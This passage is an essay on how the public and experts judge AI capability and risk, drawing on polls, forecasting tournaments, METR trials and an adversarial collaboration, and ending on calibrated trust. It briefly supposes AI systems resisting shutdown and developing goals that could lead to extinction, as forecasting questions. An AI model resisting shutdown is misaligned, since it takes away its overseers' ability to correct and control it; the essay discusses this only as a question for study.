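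Axios points out that this makes almost anything AI companies tell the public sound suspicious. People who hear that today's AI will transform their lives compare the claim with their own experience and wonder why others are so excited. If a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing.

Members of the public associate AI with very different technologies. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. About half of adults never used a chatbot, while about a quarter used one every day. Even two people who use the same chatbot may see different abilities, because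 free versions often run smaller models or reason less, which makes them less reliable.

Social media spreads AI's most absurd mistakes, which are a poor guide to how often AI makes mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and gives an absurd answer to one in a million, or 100 a day. If the developer makes such errors ten times rarer, there are still ten a day, enough for people to keep sharing new ones. Staged demonstrations can make a system look more reliable than it is. A system that succeeds at a task only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and the company can choose to show only a successful attempt.

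*Bimodal AI Beliefs*, an essay on an online forum, argues that such differences reinforce themselves. It describes a casual user who asks a chatbot harder and harder questions until it gets a detail wrong, then dismisses it as a toy. Someone who uses it for work learns which questions to ask, gets better answers and forgives the occasional error. Their opinions drift apart because only the second person keeps collecting evidence. The essay offers no data, and it concerns beliefs about what AI can do rather than how risky it is. A heavy user might well end up both more impressed and more worried.

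### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared using GPT-5 to talking to an expert with a doctorate. On the first day, the software that decides when the model should reason at length broke down, which made it seem much less capable. Users shared the model's mistakes, such as miscounting the letter b in "blueberry".

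Many people took their disappointment as evidence about the whole field. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, wrote that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had proved wrong. Commentators who were worried about AI feared that officials would feel safe and lose interest in regulating it.

A disappointing flagship model from a leading company is some evidence of a slowdown, but not much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that progress has stalled. Suppose also that a disappointing launch has an 80% chance of happening if it has stalled and a 40% chance if it hasn't, since companies also stumble in good years. After the launch, the probability of a stall should be

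(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.46

That is a substantial change, but it still leaves a stall slightly less likely than not.

There were also specific reasons to discount this launch. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users who had kept up saw only a small improvement over the most recent one. In July 2025, OpenAI had announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model of that strength for months. GPT-5 was therefore not OpenAI's best. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, put GPT-5 at over two hours, longer than for any model it had tested before.

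AI continued to progress. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a paper on how people argue about AI, cites two developments from the following spring. Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it had found so many critical security flaws in software, and AI systems solved long-open mathematical problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came fifteen months after GPT-5 launched.

### What Americans say about AI

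If the GPT-5 launch convinced the public that AI was harmless hype, concern about AI should have fallen afterwards. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". Respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports the results.

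| Year | More excited | Equally concerned and excited | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

The last two surveys took place in June 2025 and June 2026, before and after the launch. Concern rose slightly between them, but the rise could be chance, since the 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The launch may have changed minds in Washington, but it had no clear effect on public concern in these surveys.

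The one large change came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 14 points after OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people saw what a chatbot could do. This fits both competence inference and the idea that a powerful and unfamiliar technology causes dread. It doesn't fit the idea that impressive AI wins people over. But many scientists and company leaders also issued a public statement in 2023 about the risk of human extinction, and the survey can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the warnings.

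Pollsters get different percentages depending on how they word a question about AI, but more Americans give negative answers than positive ones. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds this pattern in every one. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37% did in Pew's.

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

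Many people say they are concerned about an AI catastrophe when asked directly, but few raise it unprompted. In September 2026, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. In a June 2025 survey, Pew asked those who rated AI's risks as high to give the main reason in their own words. Only 17% mentioned losing control of AI, which is about one in ten of all adults. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, which were more than a year apart, but much of the gap is probably because people agree to a worry more readily than they volunteer it.

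### Does finding AI unimpressive make it seem safer?

The same June 2025 survey comes close to testing the affect heuristic, because it included separate questions about AI's risks and benefits for society. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57% rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. If the two ratings were unrelated, about 14% (0.57 × 0.25) would be expected to rate both as high.

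People who saw great benefits were no less likely to see great risks. Of those who rated the benefits as high, 60% (15 out of 25) also rated the risks as high, compared with 56% (42 out of 75) of everyone else. The affect heuristic predicts a clear difference in the other direction. Including respondents who were unsure about both questions could mask a weak difference in that direction. On the assumption most favourable to the heuristic, about 70% of people who rated the benefits as medium or low also rated the risks as high, compared with 60% of those who rated the benefits as high.

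These figures also give little support to the idea that people who are unimpressed by AI feel safe from it, although rating AI's benefits is different from rating its capabilities. Someone could rate the benefits as low because they think AI doesn't work, or because they think it works very well for employers and badly for workers. Testing the idea properly would require asking the same people what they think AI can do and how dangerous they think it is, and Pew's chapter on risks and benefits doesn't compare those two beliefs.

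Public opinion of AI's usefulness is moderate. In *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center found that 20% of Americans consider AI summaries in search results extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not very useful or useless. In the February 2026 survey, 30% of all adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so about six in ten users thought chatbots made them more productive. Yet Pew also found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one.

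Use and worry can therefore rise together. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the question changed slightly, while the share who were concerned stayed at about half. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 are the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

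Slovic's dimension of unfamiliarity would suggest the opposite, and that prediction fits other countries better. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that older people and those who use the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Perhaps familiarity calms people when a technology doesn't harm them, but many young Americans are encountering AI just as they look for their first job.

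The Next Web (2026) reports that 60% of people who never use chatbots gave lack of interest as the reason. This may reflect a low opinion of AI, but it could equally come from having no use for chatbots.

### The public and AI experts

If the public's worries came mainly from misjudging what AI can do, people who know the technology should have very different views. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It found the experts among authors and speakers at 21 conferences. The table shows some results from Pew's report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

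| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public and AI experts disagree sharply about whether AI will do good, but they agree that it is unreliable and have similar views of AI companies. So the gap can't come simply from the public noticing errors that experts know are unimportant. Part of it may come from the groups' different circumstances. An AI researcher and a call-centre worker could agree about what AI can do, yet correctly reach different conclusions about whether it will benefit them.

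Among the experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. The experts were volunteers and Pew did not weight their answers, so the percentages describe only those who replied.

The public may have underestimated AI in at least one occupation. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The gap could be human projection if people think driving needs human eyes and judgment. It could also reflect different guesses about how quickly haulage companies and regulators would accept driverless trucks.

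### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

The stories people hear about AI combine judgments of ability with judgments of harm. Meredith Ringel Morris, who proposed the jaggedness index with colleagues, developed the VET framework to separate them. Valence is how good or bad a story makes AI seem. Effectiveness is how capable and reliable AI seems. Trajectory is how fast its abilities, adoption and effects seem to be growing. Morris uses the three to describe four stories common in the American media.

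| Story | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Essays by the heads of AI companies about abundance and cured diseases |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* |

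Morris thinks all four stories distort people's judgment of AI. Hype encourages people to generalise from AI's strengths to tasks it does badly. Doom may also make people trust AI too much, because it presents AI as extremely effective. People who believe the denial story ignore the evidence that AI is useful for programming, medicine and mathematics, and often hold it to a standard of perfection that no doctor or official meets. Normalcy may leave people unprepared if AI advances faster than earlier technologies did.

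The framework helps explain why contempt for AI doesn't make people feel safe. Denial combines a low opinion of AI's abilities with a very negative view of its effects. People who hold this view often argue both that AI doesn't work and that its rapid adoption will do harm. These claims are compatible, though Morris finds a tension between them. An employer can replace workers with a system that does the job worse, and a state can cut a disabled woman's care because of a faulty calculation. People who hold this view may still underestimate the risk of misuse, which depends on what AI does best.

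The four stories don't cover every combination. Someone might think AI is powerful but improving slowly, or that it is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. The second view is the most accurate, but a single scale for effectiveness can't represent it. Morris mentions this unevenness, but as a fact that hype obscures rather than as a separate position. The labels also aren't neutral, since few people would call their own view denial.

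### Experiments on changing minds

Surveys can't show how seeing a particular AI failure or feat changes people's perception of risk, because those who see the most of AI already differ from everyone else. Random assignment solves this problem. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. As Morris notes, the catastrophe headlines increased fear of extinction but did not seem to lower concern about other AI risks, which suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers.

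Reading a headline is different from watching a machine succeed or fail. Manoli and colleagues measured how an AI's misdeed affects beliefs about the morality of AIs, and Anthis and colleagues measured how a tool's errors affect beliefs about AI's usefulness. Neither study shows how a clumsy error affects fear of a cyberattack. An experiment to test this would need to ask people separately how capable they think the AI is, how much they like it and how dangerous they think it is, because perceived risk could rise after a feat for several reasons.

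### Trust, jobs, politics and values

Much of public opinion about AI has little to do with AI's abilities. Pew Research Center found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. During that time, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Both parties had access to the same chatbots, so the chatbots' performance can't explain why the parties' views moved in opposite directions. The parties also split over AI companies. About 60% of each party lacked confidence in them in 2024, but by 2026 the share was 65% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans.

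Americans now differ by party affiliation on how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats consider them very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

Gallup found more people with positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. Chatbots work better in some languages than in others, and people in richer countries have better access to them. These differences do not explain public opinion by themselves, because the people with the best access to AI are not the most favourable towards it.

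Jobs are a more plausible cause. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, which found that people more often expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. Americans were the third most pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). People who fear losing their jobs to AI usually think that it can do the work, or at least that their employers will think so. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most worried people dismiss AI as a toy.

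Other objections concern values or local effects. Among Americans who rated AI's risks as high in 2025, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. One teacher wanted children to develop their own curiosity and creativity instead of leaving the difficult part of learning to AI. That objection gets stronger as AI improves, because a better chatbot leaves pupils with less to do. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) shows that opposition extends to data centers, which people can oppose without any opinion about what AI can do.

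Trusted or dramatic messengers can also change the debate without a new demonstration. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months there and warned that AI could end humanity. Axios reports that the warning drew 142 million views on the social network X and that members of Congress from both parties called for action. The warning was not the only cause, because a security incident involving OpenAI had already unsettled Washington. Most people who read the warning could not check what Coxon had seen, so they had to decide whether to believe an insider.

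Someone may oppose AI without misjudging it. A translator who knows exactly how good machine translation is may still want limits on it, and a better understanding of AI's abilities would give that translator no reason to change position. But better understanding would matter a great deal to someone who ignores the danger of cyberattacks because a chatbot miscounted some mugs, or who supports letting AI approve benefit claims because AI proved a theorem.

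## How experts judge AI progress and risk

Experts know more about AI than the public does, but each kind of expert sees a different part of what it can do. AI researchers build and test the systems, and often know a few abilities in great detail. Professional forecasters seldom have inside knowledge. They work from public data and how often similar things have happened before, and their reputations depend on accuracy. Specialists in a field that AI is entering, such as radiologists or mathematicians, can judge the quality of its work there, but they may have jobs and reputations to protect. Leaders of AI companies see models before the public does, and need investors' confidence.

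AI is entering the field of forecasting itself. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville had doubted that the models could produce insights near the limits of human knowledge, but dropped that doubt once they began solving open problems in mathematics. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition on the website Metaculus. This result is good evidence of how well AI can forecast, and more direct evidence than its success in mathematics.

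Both sides of this argument have something at stake. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters. Good Judgment sells the predictions of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) and recommends combining them with AI. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes a summary of when superforecasters expect AI to overtake them. Forecasters may also be slow to trust machines, like the security professionals Logg and colleagues studied.

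### Eighteen months of predictions

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer who also makes forecasts for an expert panel, compares what various groups expected of AI over the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd concludes that nearly everyone expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted well.

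| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes four times in five | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

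Todd was more optimistic about AI than most other forecasters but still missed badly on the first two measures. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people considered wildly fast, projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

Some predictions may prove too high, and others were about right. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have little effect on total employment or economic output so far. They underestimated AI's abilities much more than its effect on the whole economy.

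AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The failures include predictions by company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

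The two records differ partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd considers it only a little too optimistic. Which method is fairer depends on how the predictions are used. A government preparing for AI-assisted hacking would rather have a warning a year early than none, but a hospital that stopped training staff a year too soon would be short of staff.

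### The tournament and the panel

Todd chose which forecasts to score after the outcomes were known. A tournament avoids this problem by fixing its questions in advance. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran one in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity, along with many shorter-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the first 38 of the 172 questions to be resolved. Four of these were about AI's test scores, which were higher than either group had expected.

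| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average probability was 9.7% from superforecasters and 24.6% from specialists. Faster progress in language models would raise all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than four independent failures.

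The same people who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in carbon capture. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

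Since 2025 the institute has also run monthly surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, early on, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved the one on the flow of fluids in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The experts had correctly considered such a result more likely than not, but they had allowed 15 years for it.

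AI researchers outside the panel had expected this to take much longer. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

The panel has since raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026, which asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the two groups now nearly agree.

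Experts and superforecasters also nearly agree on whether and when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The survey defined it as a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in each group was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

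Surveys of this kind are easy to misread. In one early question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three outcomes. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the error in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report.

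### When experts expected too much

Experts have also overestimated how much AI would help people with real work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

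AI made the work take 19% longer. The programmers had expected it to take 24% less time, and the outside experts about 39% less. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. People can evidently use a tool every day and still misjudge how much it helps them, at least when they never see how long the same task would have taken without it.

Those tools are long out of date, and METR's later results suggest a speedup instead. In early 2026, it estimated that newer tools shortened tasks by about 18% for programmers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. By then, many programmers refused to do some of their tasks without AI, so the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR considered the results unreliable. The first trial still shows how far experts can misjudge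 a tool that already exists.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, made a similar mistake about a whole profession. In 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Ten years later, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review, there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell argues that this happened because a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. Radiologists have to see how their tasks relate to one another and adapt when something unexpected happens, so a system could read scans better than they do and still not replace them.

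### Three readings of the same failures

Experts who accept the same test results can still disagree about what the failures mean. Mitchell thinks the bizarre, unpredictable errors of language models show that any internal picture of the world they have is unlike ours. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes this view of AI as an "alien intelligence". In this view, researchers should study AI as psychologists study babies and animals, using careful controls and not assuming that a correct answer came from humanlike reasoning.

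One of Mitchell's examples is a program from 2018 that was very accurate at recognising cancerous skin lesions in photographs. It turned out to rely partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of cancers, so its score would have been a poor predictor of its accuracy in a clinic where nobody used rulers. Mitchell thinks many benchmarks have this weakness, and adds that designers of tests for people assume the test-taker hasn't memorised much of the internet.

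Mitchell's warning is a strong argument against trusting a score without knowing how the system achieved it, but a weaker argument about the limits of what AI can do. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is correct even if the process that produced it was strange. The warning matters most for work that nobody can check so thoroughly, such as a diagnosis or a legal opinion.

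Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the gap between test results and real-world use. Besides the bottlenecks that slow adoption, they see a problem in what researchers measure. In a passage Mitchell quotes, they argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less likely it is to resemble the "complex, contextual work" of a profession. If so, researchers will tend to measure the tasks AI does well and miss the ones it does badly. METR's first trial and AI's small effect on the economy so far both fit this account. The companies' revenue fits it less well, because customers are paying far more for AI than forecasters expected.

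Other experts treat AI's weak spots as temporary. Margondai and colleagues describe several that disappeared within a year or two. On a test of graduate-level science from late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%, but models overtook the experts within roughly a year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's prediction, given an 80% chance, that AI would still be unable to play a video game such as *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In June, Claude Fable finished one of the *Pokémon* games in about 50 hours, and in August the author conceded that the prediction seemed to have failed already.

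These examples show that a known weakness is a poor basis for long-range predictions, but they don't show that AI will soon have no weaknesses. Developers can work on a weakness once somebody has found it, so the famous ones should disappear first. A better test would be to search every year, with the same effort, for new questions that people find easy and the best models get wrong, and see whether they become harder to find. If AI's way of thinking is fundamentally unlike ours, researchers should keep finding such questions. Humanity's First Exam shows that they still could in 2026.

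### Profile, speed or benchmark

A forecast of AI progress can fail for at least three reasons. The forecaster may misread AI's current mix of strengths and weaknesses by wrongly inferring how it will do at one task from how it does at another. The forecaster may understand that mix but misjudge how fast it is changing. Or the forecast may concern a benchmark on which scores change unusually fast or slowly, or one that has little to do with what people care about.

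Much of the experts' recent error comes from underestimating how fast AI is improving. When the expert panel's survey opened in April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, almost exactly the average rate METR had found since 2019 for tasks that AI completes half the time. But on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts seem to have extended the old trend after a faster one had replaced it.

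Todd admits to the same mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought about low scores in the wrong way. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in some period, it is tempting to expect another two points in the next. Progress that doubles the score each time looks much the same at first:

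| Periods passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two points each time | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Doubling each time | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% |

The doubling has to slow as the score nears 100%, but by then a forecaster who added two points each time has predicted far too low a score.

Mathematics looks more like a misreading of AI's uneven abilities. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. That gap is large for people, since a brilliant student may need years of training before producing original research. De Neufville had a similar doubt about forecasting. Both writers may have assumed that tasks very hard for people would be as hard for AI, which leads to underestimates of AI. Todd also hadn't expected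 AI to master the known problems so soon, which contributed to the low forecast.

Misjudging the speed of AI progress can't explain the outside experts' error in METR's programming trial, because the question was how useful existing tools were at the time. The experts misjudged how well AI's abilities in tests would translate into help for experienced programmers working on code they knew well.

The choice of benchmark affects whether experts seem to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores predictions that 421 survey respondents made around the end of 2024 about where several measures would stand a year later. Most respondents were early in their careers and followed AI news.

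| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench and underestimated it in hacking, so they would seem either taken in by hype or complacent to someone who looked at only one of the two. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for the end of 2025. The benchmark was the same, so the difference probably came from how fast they expected AI to improve. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but within the survey, they were no more accurate than the other half.

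Measures of danger can mislead in the same way. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and similar risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI says the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. But experts expected AI to help novices much more than it did in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Experts can therefore underestimate how soon a company will judge its model dangerous while overestimating what novices will achieve with it.

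Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes overall. In benchmark forecasts, misjudged speed is probably the largest cause, because forecasts on several unrelated measures followed an outdated trend and mostly missed in the same direction. In forecasts about useful work or physical danger, misreading AI's uneven profile of abilities matters more. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking forecasters when AI will reach a given score, and then what else it will be able to do at that point.

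### Whether estimates of catastrophe turn on capability

If experts disagreed about the risk of catastrophe mainly because they disagreed about what AI can do, better measurement of its abilities should narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar idea in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposing views investigate together why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) examines the limits of this method.

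In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, argued and searched for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed.

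One of the best questions they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether, by 2030, a testing group would judge that AI could operate on its own in dangerous ways, including resisting being shut down. They expected even this answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. The chance of a catastrophe from very capable AI is

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given very capable AI)

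The worried group's estimate was about 167 times the sceptics'. If the groups had disagreed only about the first factor, the sceptics would have had to put the chance of very capable AI by 2100 at 0.6% or less. That seems unlikely, because the median superforecaster on the 2026 panel put the chance of general intelligence before 2100 at 80%. The panel was made up of different people, who were asked about a lower standard after three more years of AI progress, but the gap between the worried group and the sceptics is so large that much of it must come from the second factor.

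The participants disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. If an AI proved a famous theorem, that might change someone's view of how fast AI is advancing, but it would have little bearing on whether AI will have dangerous goals or whether governments will react in time.

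Timing may explain some of the gap. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Because the question changed both the period and the range of harms, we can't tell which change brought the estimates closer.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and how each would affect the American economy. The 69 economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, close to the 62% from the 52 AI experts and the 55% from the 38 superforecasters. Even "slow" progress meant AI that could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced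 person a day.

The experts differed far more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would progress. For the rapid scenario, economists' 80% ranges for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens, while another gives it a 20% chance and expects 7%. If both expect 2% growth otherwise, their overall forecasts are 2.1% and 3.0%. Adopting the second economist's view of AI progress would raise the first's forecast only to 2.2%, while adopting the second's view of its effects would raise it to 2.5%. Karger and colleagues used a statistical version of this comparison and found that beliefs about effects explained most of the disagreement. Differences within each group were also larger than those between groups, so whether someone is an economist or an AI researcher is a poor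 guide to what they expect.

Experts could agree about economic growth and still disagree about extinction. But the tournament gives another reason to doubt that skill at judging AI progress settles questions of risk. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe than the rest. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

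People who disagree about the size of the risk don't always disagree about what to do. Many of the sceptics in the adversarial study considered even their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk was high to a sceptic.

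## Calibrated trust: what it is and what improves it

Someone deciding whether to let an AI system answer a customer or check a contract can't wait for experts to agree about catastrophic risk. They need calibrated trust, which means believing the system is as reliable as it actually is on each kind of task.

Suppose a system gets 95% of one kind of task right and 45% of another, and a user has equal numbers of both. The user believes it is right 70% of the time on everything. That belief matches the average but is off by 25 percentage points for each kind of task, so the user trusts the system too little on the first kind and too much on the second.

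A questionnaire that asks how much someone trusts AI can't detect this. Neither can the calibration error that Steyvers and colleagues calculated, because it groups answers by the confidence people state. This user states 70% every time, so all the answers fall into one group, 70% of them are right, and the error comes out as zero. Grouping by kind of task reveals the problem:

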